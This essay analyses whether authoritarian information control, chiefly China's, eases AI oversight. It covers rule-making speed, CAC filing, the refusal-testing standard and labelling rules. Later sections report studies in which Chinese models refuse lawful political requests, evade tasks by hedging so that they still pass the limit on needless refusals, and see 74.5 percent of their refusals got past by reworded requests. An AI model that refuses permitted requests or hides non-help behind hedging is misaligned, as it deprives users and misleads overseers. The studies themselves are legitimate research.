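# Does centralized information control make AI oversight easier, and at what cost?

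## The claim that authoritarian states can oversee AI more easily

AI oversight means making rules for artificial intelligence, checking whether companies and users follow them, and stepping in when they do not. Some writers hold that authoritarian states, whose rulers face few checks from courts, elections or a free press, can do this faster and more fully than democracies. Their example is nearly always China. Since 2021 its government has issued some of the world's first binding national rules on AI. It added them to an existing system of information control, which lets it decide what people can publish, find and share online through censorship, laws that make platforms answer for their users' posts, and network-level blocking.

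The claim that authoritarian states can oversee AI more easily is a version of a broader idea called the "authoritarian advantage". *China's Public Health Policies in Response to COVID-19* traces that idea to the mid-1990s, when some scholars argued that authoritarian governments were better than more democratic ones at starting and promoting economic growth. Researchers later applied it to epidemics. For AI, the claim is that states with few checks on power can make and enforce rules faster and more fully than democracies can.

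### Proponents and opponents

Writers most often cite speed as the advantage of authoritarian oversight. Scharre (2023), director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *How to counter China’s scary use of AI tech* that China can set AI rules faster than democratic governments "since it can simply dictate which uses are allowed or banned". *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a 2023 Asia Society paper on two Chinese regulations, gives the same explanation, that a government "free from the burden of compromise" can settle its internal differences swiftly and in secret. Neither meant this as praise, since Scharre was warning about Chinese surveillance and the Asia Society paper dwells on how the same regulations help the party control speech and morals.

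Another version of the claim is that authoritarian states can stop a project at once. *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts an American habit of "do it until we ban it" with a Chinese system in which a company that goes ahead may be closed and its staff jailed. The author expects no meaningful American intervention in research if advanced AI arrives soon, and thinks the Chinese Communist Party is more likely to act because it cares less about profit. The post cites no case of the party stopping an AI project over safety, and the author says that trusting the party would be a mistake.

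A state may also steer AI firms from the inside. *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, a 2024 commentary in The Strategist, describes the Chinese government as a policymaker, supplier, customer and investor in the AI industry. The United Arab Emirates follows a similar pattern: a state-funded institute built its Falcon model, and the national security adviser chairs its leading AI company, G42. The commentary is about building AI, but each of these roles also gives the state a way to make companies obey. The state also has reasons to be lenient, and the commentary describes lax enforcement of privacy and intellectual property law where promoting AI takes priority.

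Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, makes the boldest recent version of the claim. Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, thinks open societies have lost the ability to govern the most advanced models, because "there is no core institution or vested authority that can impose control". In China, he writes, power is "easily used and nearly impossible ever to lose". Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, argues more modestly that much of what American AI executives now ask for, such as model evaluation, filing with regulators and government oversight, already exists in China in some form. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai, says China seems to have become the "default steward" in this field, but attributes this largely to the American retreat from cooperation under President Trump.

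Zhang (2024), then a professor at the University of Hong Kong, denies the claim most bluntly. She writes that China's AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and argues that they instead signal the government's support for the industry's growth. In her view, their leniency gives Chinese firms a short-term edge over European and American ones but risks a regulatory lag that could lead to accidents or even disasters. If she is right, China writes AI rules quickly, but those rules do little to constrain firms.

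Others doubt that an authoritarian government would hear about trouble in time. CNAS's *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which simple safety failures caused and authoritarian mishandling made worse. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter argued that censorship would make the world less likely to learn of near-accidents and reckless decisions in Chinese laboratories, and pointed to the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replied that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. That reply has some force for research secrets, but less for accidents, because journalists and departing employees can expose them more easily in the United States than in China.

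In *The 30-Day problem*, written at Oxford's school of government in 2026, Enow grants that authoritarian states can act faster, an advantage strategists call the "democracy speed gap". She objects that errors compound where nobody can challenge them, as when false positives in China's COVID-tracking apps kept people locked down.

### The bodies that regulate AI in China

Several Chinese authorities share AI oversight, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines the three main regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The CAC is named on all three. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises telecoms and the technology industry, and the Ministry of Public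 Security, which runs the police, issued the first two together with the CAC. Under the algorithm rules, the telecoms, police and market authorities can warn offenders, and in severe cases suspend a service or impose a fine. Provincial cyberspace offices pass applications from companies in their area to the CAC, while local governments handle much of the everyday enforcement. Sheehan expected the CAC's lead to grow less secure as regulation moved beyond online content, the field it knows best.

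### The argument in steps

Put together, the proponents' statements amount to an argument of roughly this form:

1. An authoritarian state can make rules quickly.
2. A few gatekeepers, such as platforms, app stores and network operators, control access to AI services, and the state controls the gatekeepers.
3. Online accounts lead to identifiable persons.
4. Punishment is credible.
5. Therefore companies and users comply more than they do in democracies.
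6. What works for content carries over to safety.

The speed of rule-making is the easiest part to check because the dates are public. The CAC and its partners published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and the final text four months later, on 31 December. The regulation on "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for synthetic media, took ten months. A draft on generative AI appeared in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and a final version took effect that August. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and brought it into force in August 2024.

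On that measure China is several times faster, but the measure overstates its lead. The EU's act covers AI as a whole, while each Chinese regulation covers only one part of the field. Sheehan also dates the party's worry about recommendation algorithms to 2017, when it moved against ByteDance's news apps, and its worry about deepfakes to between 2017 and 2019. Measured from those dates, each regulation took roughly three to five years. The deep synthesis regulation came out five days before ChatGPT.

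The Chinese drafters also had to compromise. Nine bodies issued the 2021 general guidance on algorithms. The technology company Tencent coined "deep synthesis" to replace the more alarming "deepfakes", and got the term into the regulation. The 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which chatbots may be unable to achieve, and the final version was much less restrictive. A fair test of speed would compare a narrow democratic rule with a narrow Chinese one, measuring both from when officials first took up the problem.

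Gatekeepers matter because a regulator with leverage over a few companies doesn't have to watch every user. China's algorithm rules, for example, require platforms to manually adjust their lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities. A large and lasting fall in the use of a service after an order to a gatekeeper would support this step of the argument. If users soon find another way in, the gatekeepers have too little control to support it. The same is true if people switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

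Identity control is the state's power to tie online accounts to verified people. The deep synthesis regulation requires users to register under their real names, which helps enforcement if investigators can regularly trace an unlawful video to the person who made it. Widespread trade in rented or stolen accounts would prevent this, because the registered name would belong to someone else.

Credible punishment depends on how likely a penalty is as well as how harsh it is, and the opponents' best evidence concerns likelihood. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how a proposed AI treaty would fare under China's system of government. It cites a 2025 survey of AI safety in China that calls enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry campaign-style, "selective and uneven". The system rewards local officials for growth and investment, so they have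 reason to shield a successful laboratory. Under the air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected heavy industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

Beijing can punish companies severely. In 2020 regulators blocked the stock market listing of the payments company Ant at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. Companies may well have learned from this to avoid offending the leadership rather than to follow the rules. Regular penalties for ordinary violations, including those by firms the state favours, would be better evidence that punishment is credible.

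Most of the available figures count what enforcers do, such as removing posts, registering services with the CAC and imposing fines. They don't show whether compliance is higher, which depends on results such as how much banned material people still see. A regulator that removes twice as many fake videos as last year may be working harder, or there may be four times as many to remove. To confirm the claim, someone other than the enforcer would have to measure violations before and after a rule took effect in an authoritarian state, and do the same in a democracy with a similar rule.

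The last step of the argument, from content control to safety, matters most because writers who worry about advanced AI care little about control of trending topics. Content rules govern what AI systems may say or produce and how their output must be marked. Frontier safety rules address severe dangers from the most capable models, such as help with making weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control. China's binding regulations are mostly content rules, with some protections for workers, consumers and personal data. California, Illinois and New York have passed frontier safety laws that require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

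The third version of China's AI safety governance framework, published in September 2026, covers the frontier dangers of loss of control and the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technology. But it is guidance, and Carr quotes a Carnegie analysis of an earlier version which found that the aim was to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions". Carr thinks Chinese filing and assessment do some of what independent evaluators inside AI companies would do. But the resemblance is partly in form only. Assessors can check whether a chatbot repeats forbidden political claims by reading its answers, but they need specialist tests to find out whether a model could help to build a weapon. A dangerous capability may also exist in the laboratory long before the public can use the model.

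What Chinese leaders want to prevent also bears on whether control of speech carries over to control of dangerous capabilities. Gardels reproduces a list of AI threats by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. It puts fabricated political rumours and propaganda first and automated hacking second, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos among the examples. The party's fears about cyberattacks therefore overlap with those of Western safety researchers. But Gardels writes that in China aligning AI with humans means aligning it with the party. Evidence that Chinese regulators had delayed or changed a model because of a dangerous capability unrelated to its speech would support the carry-over. *Local detours on a narrow path* expresses doubts but accepts that strong national mandates and the party committees inside companies could embed safety commitments in Chinese laboratories.

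### Regime type and state capacity

Even if China oversees AI better than some democracy does, the cause might be state capacity rather than regime type. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on money, trained staff and clear lines of authority. Regime type is how rulers gain power and what restrains them. A democracy or an authoritarian state with high capacity will look effective from outside.

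*Compensating for the 'Authoritarian Advantage' in Crisis Response* (Schwartz 2012) compares how China and Taiwan handled SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, in 2003. Both had built health systems around prevention, then shifted towards curative care in the 1980s. Taiwan had most of the advantages, since it was richer, it was an island, and the disease reached it in March 2003, four months after the first cases in China. It still did worse. China reported 5,327 cases and 349 deaths, and Taiwan reported 346 cases and 37 deaths. Using Schwartz's population figures, that is about 4 cases per million people in China and 15 in Taiwan. About 7 percent of patients died in China, compared with 11 percent in Taiwan.

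Schwartz attributes the gap to central decisions, public support and control of the media's message, all of which China's system made easier. Once the leadership had declared a crisis, it put a vice-premier in charge of the health ministry and had local officials report to the centre every day. Hospitals checked everyone for fever at the gate, and designated doctors and nurses stayed on site for up to three months. Neighbourhood committees watched for people returning from affected regions.

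In Taiwan, rival parties ran the capital and the national government and cooperated badly, and ministers held back from unpopular measures because they feared the voters. The authorities quarantined 131,132 people and punished 286 for breaking the rules, but 89 percent of new cases in the second, worse phase of the outbreak arose inside hospitals, where home quarantine could do little. Schwartz also rejects the Taiwanese government's explanation that its exclusion from the World Health Organization (WHO) was to blame. The information did reach Taiwan, through the WHO's website and American experts, but the government failed to pass it on to the hospitals.

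Some of this came from democracy itself, through party rivalry, fear of voters, and a press that spread panic to win readers. Much of it was administrative weakness. Taiwan's emergency law did not spell out who was responsible for what. Officials took more than twelve days to classify a suspected case, while patients often waited in general wards. In mid-May, two months into the outbreak, hospitals still had no guidelines for infection control. Because the state paid hospitals by the number of patients, many hospitals avoided reporting probable cases that might scare patients away. Schwartz notes that Taiwan's capacity to handle epidemics had eroded before SARS arrived. He recommends changes that a democracy can make, such as settling the roles of central and local government in advance, training trusted civic groups, and setting up an emergency news outlet with a non-partisan spokesperson.

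The two cases differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of regime type, and Schwartz does not present it as the only cause. His Chinese figures also come from a government that at first hid the outbreak. The case curve spikes in late March and early April, when the government stopped concealing cases. Everything he credits to the authoritarian advantage happened after that, when censorship had already caused rumour and panic. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Schwartz (2020) added the reservation that large campaigns depend in the long run on trust, which is hard to keep in a secretive system.

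COVID-19 also provided a better test, because Taiwan was a democracy in both outbreaks, so its regime type cannot explain why it did badly in the first and well in the second. The New Republic described how Taiwan halted contagion and let much of normal life resume, as China had done by much blunter means. South Korea also learned from an earlier outbreak. According to Global Policy's *State Responses to COVID-19*, its government failed to inform the public properly about MERS, a related disease, in 2015, and afterwards made transparency a priority and chose lead officials for expertise over party loyalty.

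The same reasoning applies within China, where the regime is the same but results vary by sector. *Local detours on a narrow path* compares the air pollution plan, which local officials undermined for years, with civil nuclear power, which is by most accounts a success. In the nuclear sector, technically competent regulators work inside party-led ministries, and international inspectors visit under treaty. This explanation for the sector's success does not involve control over what citizens can read.

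The United States is a further complication because its federal government has not tried very hard to oversee AI. The Trump administration favours what it calls a "minimally burdensome" approach and, as Carr notes, has sought to limit stricter state laws. Some of the difference in the number of rules between China and the United States therefore reflects what each government wants to do rather than what it can do.

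## Filing and testing AI models before release

Filing is the Chinese state's most direct control over AI companies, because a company needs official acceptance before it can offer a service to the public. The 2023 regulation on generative AI, known as the Interim Measures, requires filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the regulations do not define. Pi, Li and Singh found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) that in practice this means every public-facing AI service in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the Measures do not apply to internal research and use.

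### From application to approval

The procedure grew out of an older, much lighter one. Since March 2022, companies that run recommendation algorithms have had to enter them in an online CAC register within ten working days of starting the service, which is too late to stop a launch. Regulators added a separate, more demanding procedure for chatbots, although the 2023 Measures refer to the existing register and their text alone suggests that the same requirement would apply. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs the new procedure from official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it.

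A company normally starts with the old register. It submits its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a security self-assessment on a CAC template. The CAC has separate templates for seven kinds of algorithm, from ranking systems to generative services. Lawyers described this stage as largely a formality.

A public-facing generative service then goes through the model filing. The company submits another self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can question the model before release. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company trains the model further and resubmits it, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC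 passes the testing to outside agencies, though it is unclear which. The service then receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a published list.

Pi and colleagues describe the same mix of online forms and offline testing, and they found no explicit legal basis for the offline testing. Officials seem to have improvised it. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and that formal law-making might follow.

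If a company's product simply calls a model that another company has already filed, the company only has to register the product with the local cyberspace office and needs no national filing of its own.

By the end of 2025 the authorities had completed 748 filings and 435 of these local registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of each total came in 2025. The latest official count, 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on the services filed in September and October.

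Registration, the lighter route, is growing much faster than filing. In May and June 2026 the authorities completed 120 filings and 68 registrations, according to Yicai's news item on the mid-year totals, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In September and October they completed 133 filings and 224 registrations. This must be partly because there are now many more filed models to build on. A lawyer also told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was thinking of keeping the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. Local registration may therefore also be a way to save officials' time.

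### What the standard tests

The self-assessment follows a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for model filing. Some of the companies that must meet the standard helped draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

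The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, and a minimum number of blocked keywords for the risks that matter most to censors and moderators.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, pornography, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
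| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | No minimum | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive uses such as medicine or finance | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unreliable answers | No minimum | 20 |

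Content moderators anywhere would recognize much of this list. Chinese requirements differ from those of a democracy in the first group, which makes criticism that "harms the national image" a safety defect, just like pornography. The list has no entry for help with building weapons, for cyberattacks or for loss of human control. The closest entries cover promoting terrorism and, more generally, endangering national security.

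Testing begins with the training data. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, assessors read at least 4,000 items, of which 96 percent must be clean, and run software over at least a tenth of the filtered data, of which 98 percent must be clean.

For the model itself the company prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of questions, which it updates every month:

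- The main bank holds at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse covers the 17 political and discrimination risks. Assessors draw at least 300, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them.
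- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age and health. Assessors again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The last bank exists because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse anything that mentioned China. The 90 percent mark also sensibly applies to the model's own output, before any outside filter removes or replaces it, so companies have to train the restrictions into the model and can't rely on a keyword filter alone.

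The pass marks are averages, so they are less demanding than they look. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on inciting subversion, and a model could fail all of them and still score above 90 percent. Presumably no company would risk this with subversion, since officials ask their own questions through the test accounts. A model could more easily pass while failing the questions on a risk that interests officials less, such as discrimination by occupation.

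Accuracy has a pass mark only for the sensitive uses in the last group. For other uses, assessors only check that the company has taken technical measures to improve it.

Another problem is that the company writes the question banks from which the assessors sample. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, also thought it unclear how far the stricter parts could be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and change their models often.

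### After approval

A service remains under supervision after approval. The provider must show its model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must report changes to its filed information within ten working days and repeat its own safety assessment after a major update to the model. It must also have enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and cut off users who repeatedly type in forbidden material. A model that runs on a phone needs a keyword library on the device and a safety log that the system can upload or export. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 used such models.

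Officials also make follow-up checks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audited how well models answered politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. In its public report, the CAC credited the company BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and the security firm 360 with improving its blocking of political and pornographic content. Bit Wise heard that the CAC is regularly in contact with providers after launch, much as it has long been with social media platforms.

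This supervision partly addresses a common objection to pre-release testing, that the tested model soon changes. The CAC can re-examine a service at any time, and companies know this. Outsiders cannot tell how often it does so, or how many updates companies release without a new assessment.

### Registration or licence

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether this system lets the government decide which models the public may use or only keep a record of them. Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence before launch. Sheehan says regulators made registration more like licensing by withholding official acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

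Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than these statements suggest. Zhang calls the pre-launch assessment in the Measures a licensing requirement, the first in the world for such services, but she doubts that a state so invested in the industry will apply its rules strictly. Her view that officials are lenient is compatible with Sheehan's account of how much power they have, because officials can have the power to block a product and seldom use it.

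Some of the remaining disagreement arises because several procedures have similar names. The old algorithm register and the local registration of products that call a filed model are mostly record-keeping. In November 2025, the algorithm register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, 76 percent of which had entered only one algorithm. The model filing is different, because officials test the model and the company can't lawfully launch until they accept it. Pi and colleagues, who compared the Chinese system with Britain's, class it as pre-market approval. A company that skips it may face a forced takedown or a fine, and in extreme cases the people responsible may face criminal charges. Some app stores now refuse new listings that lack an algorithm registration number, although unfiled products were still appearing in 2026.

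The evidence on how strictly officials use this power is poor, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that it isn't really possible to fail, since a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and a delay of several months can hurt a start-up nearly as much as a refusal. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45 percent of which had completed filing. The CAC wasn't necessarily holding back the rest, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

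Provinces may also differ in how hard they test, but the evidence for this is even thinner. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that these offices just forward documents to Beijing. Bit Wise speculates that both could be true, depending on the province. There are some reasons to expect differences. Much of the testing has no written procedure, so local officials can improvise. Experience is also uneven. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu accounted for nearly 80 percent of the generative tools in the algorithm register in April 2025. Local governments also have an interest in companies passing. Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which gives it little reason to want a difficult test, although the city government pays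 the subsidy and the cyberspace offices handle the testing. Pass rates and waiting times by province would settle the question.

Britain's register, which Pi and colleagues compare with China's, covers algorithms used by the government itself. Central departments have had to record theirs since February 2024, but nobody reviews the entries before a tool goes into use, and a department that fails to register faces no formal penalty. By 2025 the register held only about eighty records. But anyone can search it and read what a tool does, what data it uses and what risks the department sees, and campaigners have used the entries to investigate government algorithms. The Chinese authorities collect far more information from companies but publish far less than Britain does, mostly a name, a purpose and a number in a downloadable document.

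Britain's register was never meant to test AI before release, so the British case doesn't show that a democracy would fail at such testing. Democracies already require medicines to be approved before sale, without controlling what citizens read. China's information control adds a ready-made list of forbidden content and a regulator with provincial offices and years of practice in making companies apply that list.

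### What the models refuse

If the tests work, they should affect how Chinese models behave. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations with each model. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent.

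When they did answer, Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, and some gave more false ones. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, however, were no less accurate than the American models.

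Pan and Xu then tested two other explanations. If the models refused because censors had already removed these subjects from Chinese training data, they should do much worse in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If Chinese companies simply built more cautious or less capable products, the gap should persist on less sensitive topics, but it shrank considerably on the 30 they tested. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect and refused far less than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with the rules having an effect, but it is only one model, and it came from an academic group that may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

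*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) scored ten models on how well they followed China's content rules. Claude 4.5, an American model, scored highest, at 98.3 percent, just ahead of the Chinese model Qwen3. Another Chinese model, Yi-34B, scored lowest, at 73.2 percent. The American and Chinese models differed most in the ideological categories. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten commercial models. It found that American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian speech restrictions applied to users elsewhere, Fortune (2026) reported.

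Comparing one company's refusal rate with another's therefore reveals little about what a model's refusals are meant to prevent. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, learned more by changing one detail of a request at a time. They tested ten models, four American, four Chinese and two small open-weight ones, on 216 lawful, peaceful political requests written in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Each request came in three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place, and only the city names and the word for the government changed. Half asked for help organising other people, such as for a petition or a strike, and half asked for help with solitary research and writing. Some supported the government and some opposed it.

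The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China and 24.0 percent of the same requests set in a foreign country. They refused 28.5 percent when the place was invented, so naming a place did not by itself cause the refusals. Kimi laid out a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none about foreign countries.

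The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would bring people together, turning down 59.7 percent of these requests and 32.6 percent of those for solitary action. The gap was similar for requests to support the government, at 53.7 and 23.6 percent. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models are less selective than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests that only criticised the government and organised nobody. Three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time when asked to classify it, so inability to tell the difference doesn't explain the refusals. One explanation Liu and colleagues consider is that companies refuse too much because letting something forbidden through is worse for them than an unnecessary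 refusal.

The broad comparison between countries was much weaker. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political set, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.243). Randomly shuffling the national labels among the eight models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Leaving out two of the American models made the difference disappear. Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' choices.

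### What testing refusals can secure

In a separate, preliminary test, Liu and colleagues reworded the requests that the Chinese models had refused in English and got past 74.5 percent of those refusals. Across all the models, how often a model refused was almost unrelated to how well its refusals held up. Only Claude and Gemini both refused often and were hard to get round. The Chinese standard has no pass mark for reworded requests. Companies are supposed to watch for hostile inputs, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs.

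Counting refusals can also understate how often models fail to help. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models often avoided the task without openly refusing, by sending the user to official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. Such replies made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. A company could therefore meet the 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals with a model that evades questions this way.

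A state that tests refusals before launch can therefore expect the model to refuse most restricted requests from ordinary users, who ask once and in plain words. That may be enough for censorship, because a regime can tolerate a few determined people finding what it hides. It protects much less well against severe misuse, where one determined person who gets the answer may be enough to cause the harm. The restriction may also be broader than the regulator intended, and a model that refuses harmless criticism deprives officials of some of what they might learn from that criticism.

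Companies and users have few ways to correct such errors. In the China chapter of a study of AI and free speech led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), Ge Chen finds that the Chinese system leaves little room for independent oversight or rights-based challenges. A democracy could borrow useful parts of the procedure, such as test accounts, question banks and a limit on needless refusals, without controlling what citizens read. It could also let outsiders check the questions and the results.

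## Labelling AI-generated content

Officials examine a model a few times, before and after launch, but labelling has to work on every clip, picture and paragraph it produces. According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the first Chinese labelling duty dates from a 2019 regulation on online audio and video, which required "prominent" labels on deepfakes without explaining what counted as prominent.

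The CAC issued the current rules with the telecoms and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. The main text, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), has only fourteen articles and is available in English from AGORA, a database of AI laws. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and gives the technical details. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the standard in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

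### One video's route through the rules

Suppose a man in Wuhan uses an AI app to generate a video of a flooded street when no street has flooded, then posts it on a short-video platform.

The app has already been through two checks. Its developer submitted labelling material as part of the filing procedure. Before listing the app, the app store had to ask whether it offers generative AI and, since it does, review the labelling documents.

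The app must then mark the clip in two ways. One is an explicit label for viewers. The standard requires text at an edge or corner of the opening frame that includes "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and also "generated" or "synthesised". The letters must be at least 5 percent as high as the frame's shorter side is long, or 54 pixels on a vertical video 1,080 pixels wide, and the label must stay up for at least two seconds. Providers must add an explicit label only where their output could confuse or mislead the public, but the standard lists text-to-video services among the typical cases.

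The implicit label goes on all AI-generated content, whether or not it could mislead anyone. It is a short entry in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the file). The entry records whether AI made the content, which provider's system made it, and a unique number for the content. It also has room for the name and number that a platform adds later, and for a digital signature to guard against tampering.

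The rules encourage but do not require providers to add a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, explained in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that watermarks are harder to remove, but many small websites lack the skill to handle them. To save costs, the metadata also records only the latest platform to carry the clip, not its whole route.

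A user can ask for a clip without the visible label. The provider may agree if it keeps a log for at least six months and its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. The metadata must stay in place. The exemption suits an illustrator who is willing to disclose AI use but doesn't want a large mark across the picture.

When he posts the clip, he must declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling tool. Since 14 June 2026 the platforms have made this hard to skip. 中国网's *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on a state-run news site, describes how users must choose one of six tags before posting, including one for AI-generated content. Platforms are supposed to withhold AI videos that lack a proper label, and to restrict or ban users who hide their use of AI.

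The platform must also check the file for itself. What it has to tell viewers depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value it records in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata showing that AI made the content | The content is AI-generated | 1 (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated | 2 (possible) |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 (suspected) |

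If the man loses the metadata and lies about the clip, only the platform's duty in the last row can expose him, and that duty is weaker than it looks. OCPL writes that platforms must actively detect AI content, but Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory. The text partly supports both readings, because it specifies what a platform must do after detecting traces of AI but not how thoroughly it must look. A platform that searches less will therefore have less to label. The June requirements push platforms to look harder, and the commentary says that they must build detection models, but it mentions no required level of accuracy.

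The rules set no penalties of their own, so regulators have to rely on older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Experts quoted in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) wanted clearer penalties.

### How companies, platforms and users behave

OCPL examined the first ten months and found that providers do label their output, but that business interests shape how they do it. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, handles labelling differently in three of its services. Its tool for making short dramas directs users to the unmarked option and explains the legal requirements. Its image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina in English) watermarks free users' work but not paying subscribers'. The overseas version of its video model Seedance 2.0, which doesn't have to follow Chinese rules, leaves the watermark off by default, and people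 in China can reach it through a VPN.

The rules don't forbid charging for output without a visible label. Where providers do this, paying customers can avoid the label, and the public has to rely on those customers' honesty and on the hidden label.

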